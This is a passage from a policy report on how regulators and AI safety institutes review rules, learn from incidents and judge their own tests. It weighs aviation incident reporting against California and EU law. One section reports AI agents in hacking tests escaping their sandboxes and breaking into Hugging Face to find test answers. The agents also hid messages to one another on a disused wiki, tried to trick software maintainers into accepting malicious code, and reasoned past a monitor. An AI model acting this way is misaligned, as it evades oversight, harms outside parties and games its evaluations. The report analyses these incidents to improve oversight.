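The recent history of the soot limit shows why they might not. In 2018 the agency announced that it would speed up its reviews and also disbanded an expert panel that had advised its staff, according to Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). In 2020 it kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. After a change of president, it lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. After another change, it asked a court to strike down its own rule, arguing that its former leaders had exceeded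 their powers and ignored the costs to business. Neither argument depended on a new discovery about soot.

In June 2026, three judges unanimously refused the request (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). In July, another court gave the agency until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that break the new limit (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). Evidence probably drove the long move towards smaller particles, but since 2018 the party in power has been a better guide to the agency's position than the state of the science.

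Fuel economy is a clearer case, because the evidence hardly had time to change before the regulator reversed its conclusion. In 2012 the US government set targets for new cars up to 2025 and promised a mid-term review of the later years. Speakers at the IRGC conference expected a difficult review, since oil had become much cheaper than the government had assumed. The EPA finished the review early and confirmed the targets in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office. Fifteen months later the agency, under new leadership, found the targets too strict, and in 2020 the government replaced them with weaker ones.

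### How often to review

Bennear and Wiener found that laws rarely give a reason for the interval they set between reviews. They argue that, in principle, the interval should be shorter when the world changes quickly and longer when reviews are expensive or disruptive.

For AI we can put rough numbers on the speed of change. AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measured the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided half the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. This length was doubling roughly every eight months, and the institute treated eight months as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. If an ability doubles every *d* months, then over a review interval of *T* months it grows by a factor of

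2^(T ÷ d)

Five years is 60 months, or 7.5 doublings, so the length of task a model can handle would grow by a factor of about 180. If a model could handle a one-hour task at the start of the cycle, its successor at the end could handle a task of about 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work.

| Time between reviews | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
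|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 4 years | 64-fold | about 4,100-fold |
| 5 years | about 180-fold | about 33,000-fold |

The institute warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast, and they should not take the larger numbers in the table literally. Danger also does not grow in proportion to the length of a task. A model that can work for a month might be no more harmful than one that can work for a week, or it might be able to carry out an attack itself instead of only helping an attacker. But the table shows that an interval taken from air pollution law is far too long for a rule that depends on what models can do.

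A legislature could also tie reviews to a set amount of change instead of a set period. If it required a review each time task length quadrupled, reviews would come every 16 months at the slower pace and every eight months at the faster one. An AI institute already takes the necessary measurements. It would have to publish them on a regular schedule, so that nobody could postpone a review by holding back a report.

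### What a review is worth

A review has value only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the danger from a new kind of model is equally likely to be high or low, and nobody knows which. In this example, with invented figures, a strict rule causes society a loss of 40 over five years if the danger is low, because it needlessly holds back useful products. A lenient rule causes a loss of 100 over the same period if the danger is high. A rule that fits the danger causes no loss. The losses build up evenly over the five years.

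A permanent strict rule has an expected cost of ½ × 40, or 20. Now suppose that the government starts with the strict rule and a review after one year reveals the truth. If the danger is high, the government keeps the rule and loses nothing. If the danger is low, society has lost one year's cost, which is 8, and the government relaxes the rule. The expected cost is

½ × 8 = 4

If the government corrects the unnecessary rule only half the time, society also bears half of the remaining cost of 32:

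½ × (8 + ½ × 32) = 12

The review finds the truth in both cases, but inaction loses half of the benefit. The table shows other arrangements, worked out in the same way.

| Arrangement | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Permanent lenient rule | 50 |
| Permanent strict rule | 20 |
| Strict rule, review after a year, always corrected | 4 |
| Strict rule, review after a year, corrected half the time | 12 |
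| Lenient rule, review after a year, always corrected | 10 |
| Lenient rule, review after a year, corrected half the time | 30 |
| Strict rule with a one-year sunset, renewed only half the time when the danger is high | 24 |

The strict rule does worse with a sunset clause than without one if legislators often fail to renew it when they should. Where a legislature is slow or divided, drafters should therefore write the rule so that inaction leads to the less harmful mistake. With these numbers, the strict rule should continue until someone relaxes it. If being too strict were the more harmful mistake, a sunset clause would make more sense.

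The example favors reviews by assuming that one year is enough to learn the truth. If learning the truth took four years, the expected cost of the strict rule would be 16 even with perfect correction, not much better than never revising it. A government can shorten the wait by requiring companies to report the relevant facts from the start.

### Revision in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains more provisions for revision than most laws. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law as hardware and training methods improve. The European Parliament or the member states can block a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also impose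 the duties on the developer of a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

Developers know roughly how much computing power a model will need before they train it, so the computing-power threshold is easy to apply. But it is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. Winter and Bullock note that models trained with modest computing power are becoming much more capable, while the price of computing falls. A fixed threshold therefore starts to miss some dangerous models and catch some ordinary ones. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation use such technical proxies sparingly. Where a law uses one, the power to update it is probably the most important part of the definition.

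The Act also schedules reviews. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. In four years, an ability that doubles every eight months would grow 64-fold. The Commission cannot change some of the Act's basic concepts itself, because that requires new legislation. For example, Winter and Bullock point out that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and that developers are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one for which they have separate duties.

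The first big revision came from outside these procedures. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

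There was some evidence for this delay, since European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. But this evidence concerned readiness, and did not show that the systems were safer than legislators had thought in 2024. There was also political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was anxious about falling behind the United States and China.

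The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin automatically a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Legislators kept only the final dates, so companies know exactly when the duties begin. If the standards are late again, the Union will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies cannot easily meet and passing another amendment.

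### California and the US government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year in light of recent evidence and recommend any changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. A yearly cycle fits the pace of AI much better than a four-year one, but the department can only recommend changes, so the old definitions stay if the legislature ignores its report. This resembles the worked example in which the review is always right but the government corrects the rule only some of the time.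 Anyone will at least be able to compare the recommendations with the law, which should make inaction visible.

The federal government was preparing a reporting rule that would have required little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send an email every few months describing the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although some conservatives doubted that the law allowed it. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Nobody had yet collected enough reports to judge whether they were useful, so the decision was not based on evidence. A rule that rests on one president's order may be too easy for the next president to revise.

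In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because they thought Congress would probably not lift it early, even if it turned out to be a mistake. Congress passes few laws, with only 27 in 2023.

### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They think AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody can say how, and that a government needs years to build the expertise to regulate it well. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on preparation. They propose reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, more funding for testing bodies and better pay for their staff, definitions that agencies can update, and if-then commitments. Taxpayers would bear the main cost instead of developers.

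This responds directly to Collingridge's dilemma by trying to help a government understand the technology before it becomes entrenched. In the worked example, however, it corresponds to starting with a lenient rule, which costs 10 with perfect correction, compared with 4 for starting strict. Winter and Bullock would dispute the figures. They think early rules aimed at poorly understood risks often miss their target and are hard to remove, so a strict rule might cost far more than 40 and prevent less than 100. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

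Their strategy depends heavily on the government acting once the evidence arrives. If it corrects a lenient rule only half the time, the expected cost rises from 10 to 30. If-then commitments address this risk, because legislators agree to the duty before anyone knows which company it will affect. Without them, a government might learn more about a danger without acting on it. For harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous model for anyone to download, even the first year of lenient rules might be too long.

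### Uncertainty, loosening and capture

Companies often prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that might change. Bennear and Wiener acknowledge that the prospect of change can lead a firm to postpone an investment, or to resist complying in the hope that the next review will relax the rule. But they also think that people who disagree about a new rule may accept it more readily if they know they can reopen the question.

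Changing the rules does more harm when investments last longer. A power station runs for decades, so a new limit on soot can spoil a plan made twenty years earlier. Developers replace frontier models within months and can adapt the next one to a new threshold if they have reasonable notice. A government can reduce the uncertainty further by fixing the review dates, limiting what each review may change, and setting a notice period before any change takes effect.

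A more serious concern is that reviews may only ever weaken rules. American presidents have often presented reviews as a way to cut burdens on business. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to find regulations to weed out. In its recommendation *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, mentions the risk of weakening regulations when some may need strengthening. But McCray and colleagues found that air quality reviews had tightened some limits and relaxed others, and the EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

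The worked example gives a sense of how much bias a review can tolerate. Suppose that the review always relaxes an unnecessary rule, but also has a chance *q* of relaxing one that society needs. The expected cost of starting strict becomes

½ × 8 + ½ × q × 80 = 4 + 40q

This exceeds the 20 of a permanent strict rule once *q* is above 0.4. If the government also corrects unnecessary rules only half the time, the figure becomes 12 + 40*q*, and a one in five chance of a wrong relaxation makes the review worthless. People who distrust the reviewer can therefore reasonably prefer a rigid rule, as the environmental groups seem to. A legislature could reassure them by making rules harder to relax than to tighten, for example by requiring published evidence that the danger is lower than it once seemed.

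Each review of a rule gives an industry another chance at capture, which happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. A large developer can send lawyers and scientists to every review. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups fear being at a disadvantage if they have to fight for the same rule repeatedly. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* recommends that agencies publish their review plans and explain afterwards what information they considered and whom they consulted. That would let outsiders see whether a review had relied on the industry's own figures.

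All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified also separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. An AI institute is well suited to assessing the evidence. It could publish how fast abilities are growing and whether a threshold still picks out the most dangerous models, and leave the decision to a minister or a legislature. Since an institute depends on developers for access, the reviewers would need some evidence from other sources, including reports of real incidents. They would also need protection from the government, which the EPA's advisers lacked in 2018.

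## How an institute learns from incidents and its own errors

Incident reporting schemes require or invite people to tell a public body about failures and near misses. They can help an AI institute learn of dangers its own tests missed, but only if somebody notices the event, reports it, works out why it happened and tells someone who can make changes. In several AI incidents that became public in 2026, this process stalled partway through.

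### How aviation separates causes from blame

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received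 more than two million reports. They are evidence of which mistakes are possible, but not of how often they happen, because pilots choose what to report.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Under the international convention on aviation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Congress has barred lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors and regulators can still pursue a negligent airline, but they have to build their own case. People therefore risk less by telling the board what went wrong.

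The board ends its investigations with recommendations. When it sends one to the FAA, the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for a refusal. Airlines, manufacturers and agencies have adopted roughly four in five of the board's recommendations.

### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software to work through a task in many steps. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well such agents could hack, some of them escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

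OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know the significance of what the team had seen. Staff rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

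Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It already used automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning on much of its other work, but not on these tests. In August it reported that the monitoring it had by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because staff had used the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

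OpenAI now requires that monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to software tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also halted some training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

A second OpenAI case came to light in September, when outside researchers found that the company's agents had spent two months leaving messages for one another on a disused German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

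On 28 July, security staff at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a system on which colleagues were testing AI agents' hacking abilities, and they stopped the tests within an hour. Agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

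Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's runs. That share is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A decision record with a review date might have prompted staff to reconsider sooner. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing checks that every task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an agent's action as it happens.

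On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, but the search missed some records. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, staff found the missing records and a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

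Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It had first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as a simulation. After re-running parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and acknowledged that it should not have relied on the models' own statements. Closing the internet connection would have seemed enough under the first explanation, but the second also implicated the models' behaviour. Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that one type would have missed the worst of them because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

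| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July | An OpenAI team saw early signs in May; Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Tests at the British institute | 25–28 July | The institute's security staff | 4 August |
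| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | During tests before release | Anthropic, from old records | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in August | In its later assessment |

The resemblance to 1974 is uncomfortable. Anthropic's first incident happened six months before the others became public, and OpenAI's team saw its first signs two months before the British tests went wrong. With a confidential reporting system like NASA's, a warning could have reached the other testers in the spring. The British institute might not have closed its internet connection, but it would have had a reason to reconsider the connection before 25 July.

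### What the law required

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If life is in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

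The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The California Assembly's analysis defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is debatable whether that exclusion applies to OpenAI, because the company was testing skill at hacking, not willingness to evade its own controls. In aviation, a comparable event would count as a near miss, which NASA's system was set up to collect.

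Large developers must also send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but the state learns only what the developer chose to assess.

The state responded fairly quickly to the gap. In September the governor ordered agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Reich, the philosopher who had worked at the US institute, was among the advisers. Ziosi and researchers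 at several institutions studied how California is applying SB 53. Their study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), likewise concludes that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the deadline at five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when. TNW points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. The duty also begins only when a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in never did.

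act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* relays the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, the office that receives the report can also order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This is the arrangement American pilots distrusted when the FAA collected their reports.

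After the wiki case, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. It came with six reports from the previous six months. A voluntary scheme can cover harmless misbehaviour that the law leaves out, but OpenAI decides what qualifies.

### Who must act on a report

| | American aviation | California | European Union |
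|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The safety board; NASA for near misses | The emergency office | The AI Office |
| Can the recipient punish? | No | No, but the attorney general can sue | Yes |
| Are near misses included? | Yes, voluntarily | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Who has to respond? | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | Nobody, by any set date | Nobody, by any set date |

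California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the law does not require it to investigate them or require developers to follow its advice. The section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires the office to send a report on incidents to the legislature and the governor. In the EU, the main constraint may be staffing. Just before its new powers took effect, the responsible unit had 36 people, according to TNW.

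In the Hugging Face case, the company under investigation decided what the investigators could examine. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and both published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. But Mission Local reports that their access covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. That left OpenAI to explain why the May warning led to no action. An investigation opened by California's attorney general may also explain this, but people are likely to speak less openly to a prosecutor.

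Anthropic gave METR better terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It still depended on Anthropic's consent.

An AI institute that is not a regulator could do for developers what the safety board does for airlines. It would receive confidential reports, choose the scope of its own investigations and publish recommendations. The developer or minister concerned would have to respond within 90 days. If the institute itself was involved, as in July, a separate investigator would have to handle the case. Germany could set up its new institute this way from the start, since developers already worry that what they tell its staff may reach an enforcement agency.

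### Reviews after a rule takes effect

Some failures never cause an incident that anyone notices. A post-implementation review looks for them by checking, some years after a rule takes effect, whether the rule had its expected effects. When British ministers make new regulations that affect business, they are normally supposed to require such a review every five years.

Officials often fail even to plan evaluations. The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Evaluating government spending* (2021) that robust evaluation plans covered only 8 per cent of the £432 billion committed to major government projects. Projects with 64 per cent of the money had no evaluation arrangements. The figures are for projects, not regulations, but the same departments are responsible for both.

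Completed reviews can also fail to establish whether a rule worked. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office counted more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006. The agencies more often assessed how well they had implemented a rule than whether it had achieved its aim. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies probably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, so this difference does not mean that mandatory reviews are useless.

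When people compare predictions with results, they sometimes find large errors. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget collected 47 rules for which researchers had estimated effects both before and after the rules took effect. The predicted ratio of benefits to costs was roughly right for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14. The rules were not a random sample, but the results give officials some reason to be cautious about their next prediction.

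An AI institute can make reviews easier by recording what it expects when it adopts a practice. For example, if it starts requiring staff to justify internet access for tests, it could record how many tests it expects to run offline, how much lower it expects models to score as a result, and when it will check these predictions. Without that record, a reviewer two years later could tell whether staff had filled in the justification form, but not whether the requirement had helped.

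### Trials under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product on a limited number of real customers while a regulator watches. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for the isolated computers in which they test AI agents.) The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016. A firm applies, agrees limits and safeguards with the regulator, runs its trial for about six months and submits a report. The regulator can see problems before they affect many people, and the firm learns what full approval would require.

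In its 2017 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the authority reported receiving 146 applications for the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to test. About 90 per cent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent had received investment.

These results could mean only that the authority chose promising firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) partly addressed this problem by comparing firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that entered later or never did. Entry was associated with about 15 per cent more capital raised over the next two years, and a 50 per cent higher probability of raising any.

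The funding that young companies raise from investors is a reasonable measure of whether the sandbox helped them. Neither study measured whether customers were better off, how much harm the trials prevented, or how often the regulator changed a rule because of what it saw. Companies in a sandbox could raise more funding even if the regulator learned nothing from the trials.

The EU's AI Act calls for sandboxes in the member states, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. A company that follows the supervisors' guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. The protection from fines gives companies a reason to be open about problems. An institute advising on such a trial should write down beforehand what it wants to learn, such as how often users ignore a warning or how long a developer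 takes to notice a fault. It should then publish the answers along with the number of firms that succeeded.

### Scoring an institute's own forecasts

An institute that warns about future models is making forecasts, and it can check them. The law requires the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to check its own. At least once a year, the OBR publishes an assessment of how accurate its economic and fiscal forecasts were, separating the effects of new government policies from its own mistakes where it can.

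Scoring its own forecasts changed the OBR's practice, though slowly. After the financial crisis it kept predicting that productivity growth, the yearly increase in output per hour of work, would return to something like its old rate, and kept being wrong. In its 2017 forecast evaluation report, the OBR acknowledged that this assumption had become less plausible. A month later it lowered its forecast of trend productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. The new forecast was still too high, and in November 2025 the OBR lowered it again, from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent. Publishing the errors made them harder to ignore, but the forecasters still had to decide whether they had been unlucky or had misunderstood the economy.

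After inflation reached 11 per cent in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his 2024 review, he found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate but were no worse than those of comparable forecasters. More usefully, he found that the Bank's software was badly out of date and that staff made so many manual adjustments that problems in the underlying model were hard to see. He made 12 recommendations, including regular evaluation of past forecasts and more use of alternative scenarios, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them. In April 2026 it published scenarios of the kind he had in mind.

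A forecast of whether something will happen needs a different kind of score from a forecast of inflation. Meteorologists developed the Brier score for this purpose. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an institute gives each of five dangerous abilities a 20 per cent chance of appearing within a year, and four of them appear. It scores 0.64 for each of those four and 0.04 for the other, which is an average of 0.52. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. If the institute had answered 60 per cent, it would have scored 0.20.

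Errors like this are common in forecasts of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 per cent by September.

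The OBR was too optimistic about productivity for years, and most AI forecasters were too cautious about progress. In both cases the errors ran in one direction, so a forecaster can adjust for them. But many of the AI questions depended on how fast models improved, so ten wrong answers may all come from one mistake about that. Eighteen months is also a short record, and if an institute doubled all its estimates, they could be too high if progress slowed.

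In 2026 the British institute, AISI, reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. This was an honest correction, but to score its forecast the institute would also have to state what it had expected, how far off it was and whether its other forecasts had erred in the same way.

### Judging the institute itself

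The British institute, AISI, has published several lessons about its methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a way to handle short deadlines. The institute runs quick automated tests first. If the results are worrying, specialists look more closely for one or two weeks, and several weeks of intensive study follow if necessary. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how often the quick tests would miss a danger that slower ones would find. In 2026 it reported that limits on how much computing an agent could use had affected its measurements, and that raising the limits changed how capable a model appeared.

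The institute's response to the July incident is the best evidence that it learns from mistakes. By 28 September, two months later, it had a new, repeatable test of whether models attempt similar attacks in simulations, and had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than the company's earlier models. The institute published an update on its security changes on 1 October and a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October.

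The institute is less open about its errors when nothing forces it to disclose them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's then director, lists ten achievements and no errors or missed goals. Most organisations write their annual reviews this way. The OBR's reports on its forecasts are different because the law specifies their subject, so the staff cannot choose a more flattering one.

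No AI institute appears to publish a regular score of its forecasts. None seems to report how often others later found a serious danger in a model it had tested, or what proportion of its recommendations developers accepted. These last two figures would need careful reading, because an institute that tested only the most dangerous models would miss more dangers than an institute that tested easy cases, and a developer can accept a recommendation without carrying it out properly. Still, a fall in either figure over several years would give Parliament something specific to ask about.

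An outsider should check these figures and the institute's work as a whole. The OBR's non-executive members must commission an external review at least every five years, and reviewers have included the OECD and a former head of Canada's parliamentary budget office. The British AI institute asked METR to review the July incident, but had not agreed the scope when it announced the review. METR has also been investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its experience makes it a sensible choice, but so few organisations are qualified to investigate that a blind spot at one could affect the lessons everyone draws. A reviewer from aviation or medicine might know less about AI but notice more about how staff handle warnings.

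### Why adaptive management often fails

Ecologists have tried for decades to build this kind of learning into public decisions. In adaptive management, officials treat a policy as an experiment. They predict its effects, carry it out, measure the results and adjust. For example, a fisheries agency that does not know how many salmon a river can support might let far more adults spawn for several years and count their offspring.

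Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped to develop the method, wrote in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997) that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan such programmes. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those were well designed. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), he reviewed more than 100 cases and found that most had failed. Agencies lacked the money for extra monitoring, decision-makers did not want to admit uncertainty, and few people were willing to do the long work of organising an experiment. In the salmon example, fishers would lose part of their catch immediately, and any benefit would come years later, possibly to somebody else.

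American agencies often promise adaptive management without setting up the steps it needs. *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies* (2016), by the law professors Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl, reviewed the federal court decisions on adaptive management plans up to the start of 2015. The plans that judges criticised tended to lack clear objectives, a measurable threshold for action, or a commitment to a particular action once that threshold was reached. Fischman and Ruhl called this "AM-lite". The average plan may be better, since people sue over the worst ones.

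OpenAI's new alert procedure, as written, avoids this weakness because it requires a specified action within 30 minutes of a severe alert. An AI institute could write its own procedures the same way. For example, if agents acted outside their task in more than 1 per cent of runs, staff would stop all tests with internet access until an outside reviewer had approved new controls. In July the British institute's figure was 8 per cent, but nobody was measuring it while the tests ran.

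The institute also has an advantage over fisheries agencies, because it can run an experiment in weeks and repeat it. It could give one team ten days with a model and another team thirty, then compare what they find. The second team's time would have to come from testing another model, so a director under pressure will always have a reason to postpone the comparison. Ministers could protect it by setting aside part of the budget for checking the institute's own methods.

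## What safety tests can and cannot show

Since its founding in November 2023, the British institute has refused to designate any system as "safe" or to take responsibility for releases. Three months later, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) added that the tests were "preliminary in nature" and did not amount to a comprehensive assessment. The institute did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate. It lacked the capacity to test every model they released and described its work as a secondary check.

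The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also asked the institute to research which claims its evaluations could support. AISI gave a partial answer in October 2024, saying that the science was too young for anyone to certify a system and that a test provided a "snapshot" of what a model could do and where it was vulnerable.

Certifying that a model is safe is difficult because the claim depends on what the model did not do in tests. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers learn that it can, but they learn much less if it fails, because it might have succeeded on another attempt, with better tools or on a task they did not set.

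### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of misbehaving in every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is high, a clean record is very unlikely. The value of *p* that gives a clean record only a 5 per cent chance is called the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. With 30 trials or more, it is close to

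3 ÷ *n*

If testers run 300 trials and see no failures, they can conclude that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. The table uses the exact formula for the two smallest numbers because the short formula is inaccurate there.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent |
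| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1.5 million | 2 in a million |

In the earlier example, 50 models a year shared a tolerable risk of disaster, which gave each release a limit of 2 in a million. If each trial took an expert one hour, 1.5 million trials would keep about 900 people busy for a year. Automated trials are far cheaper, but even 1.5 million of them might not be enough, because the limit covered everything a model did during its life and each trial covers only one task. A popular model might carry out a million tasks a day, so a failure rate of 2 in a million would mean two failures a day. Testers would then need to know how many of those failures could lead to a disaster.

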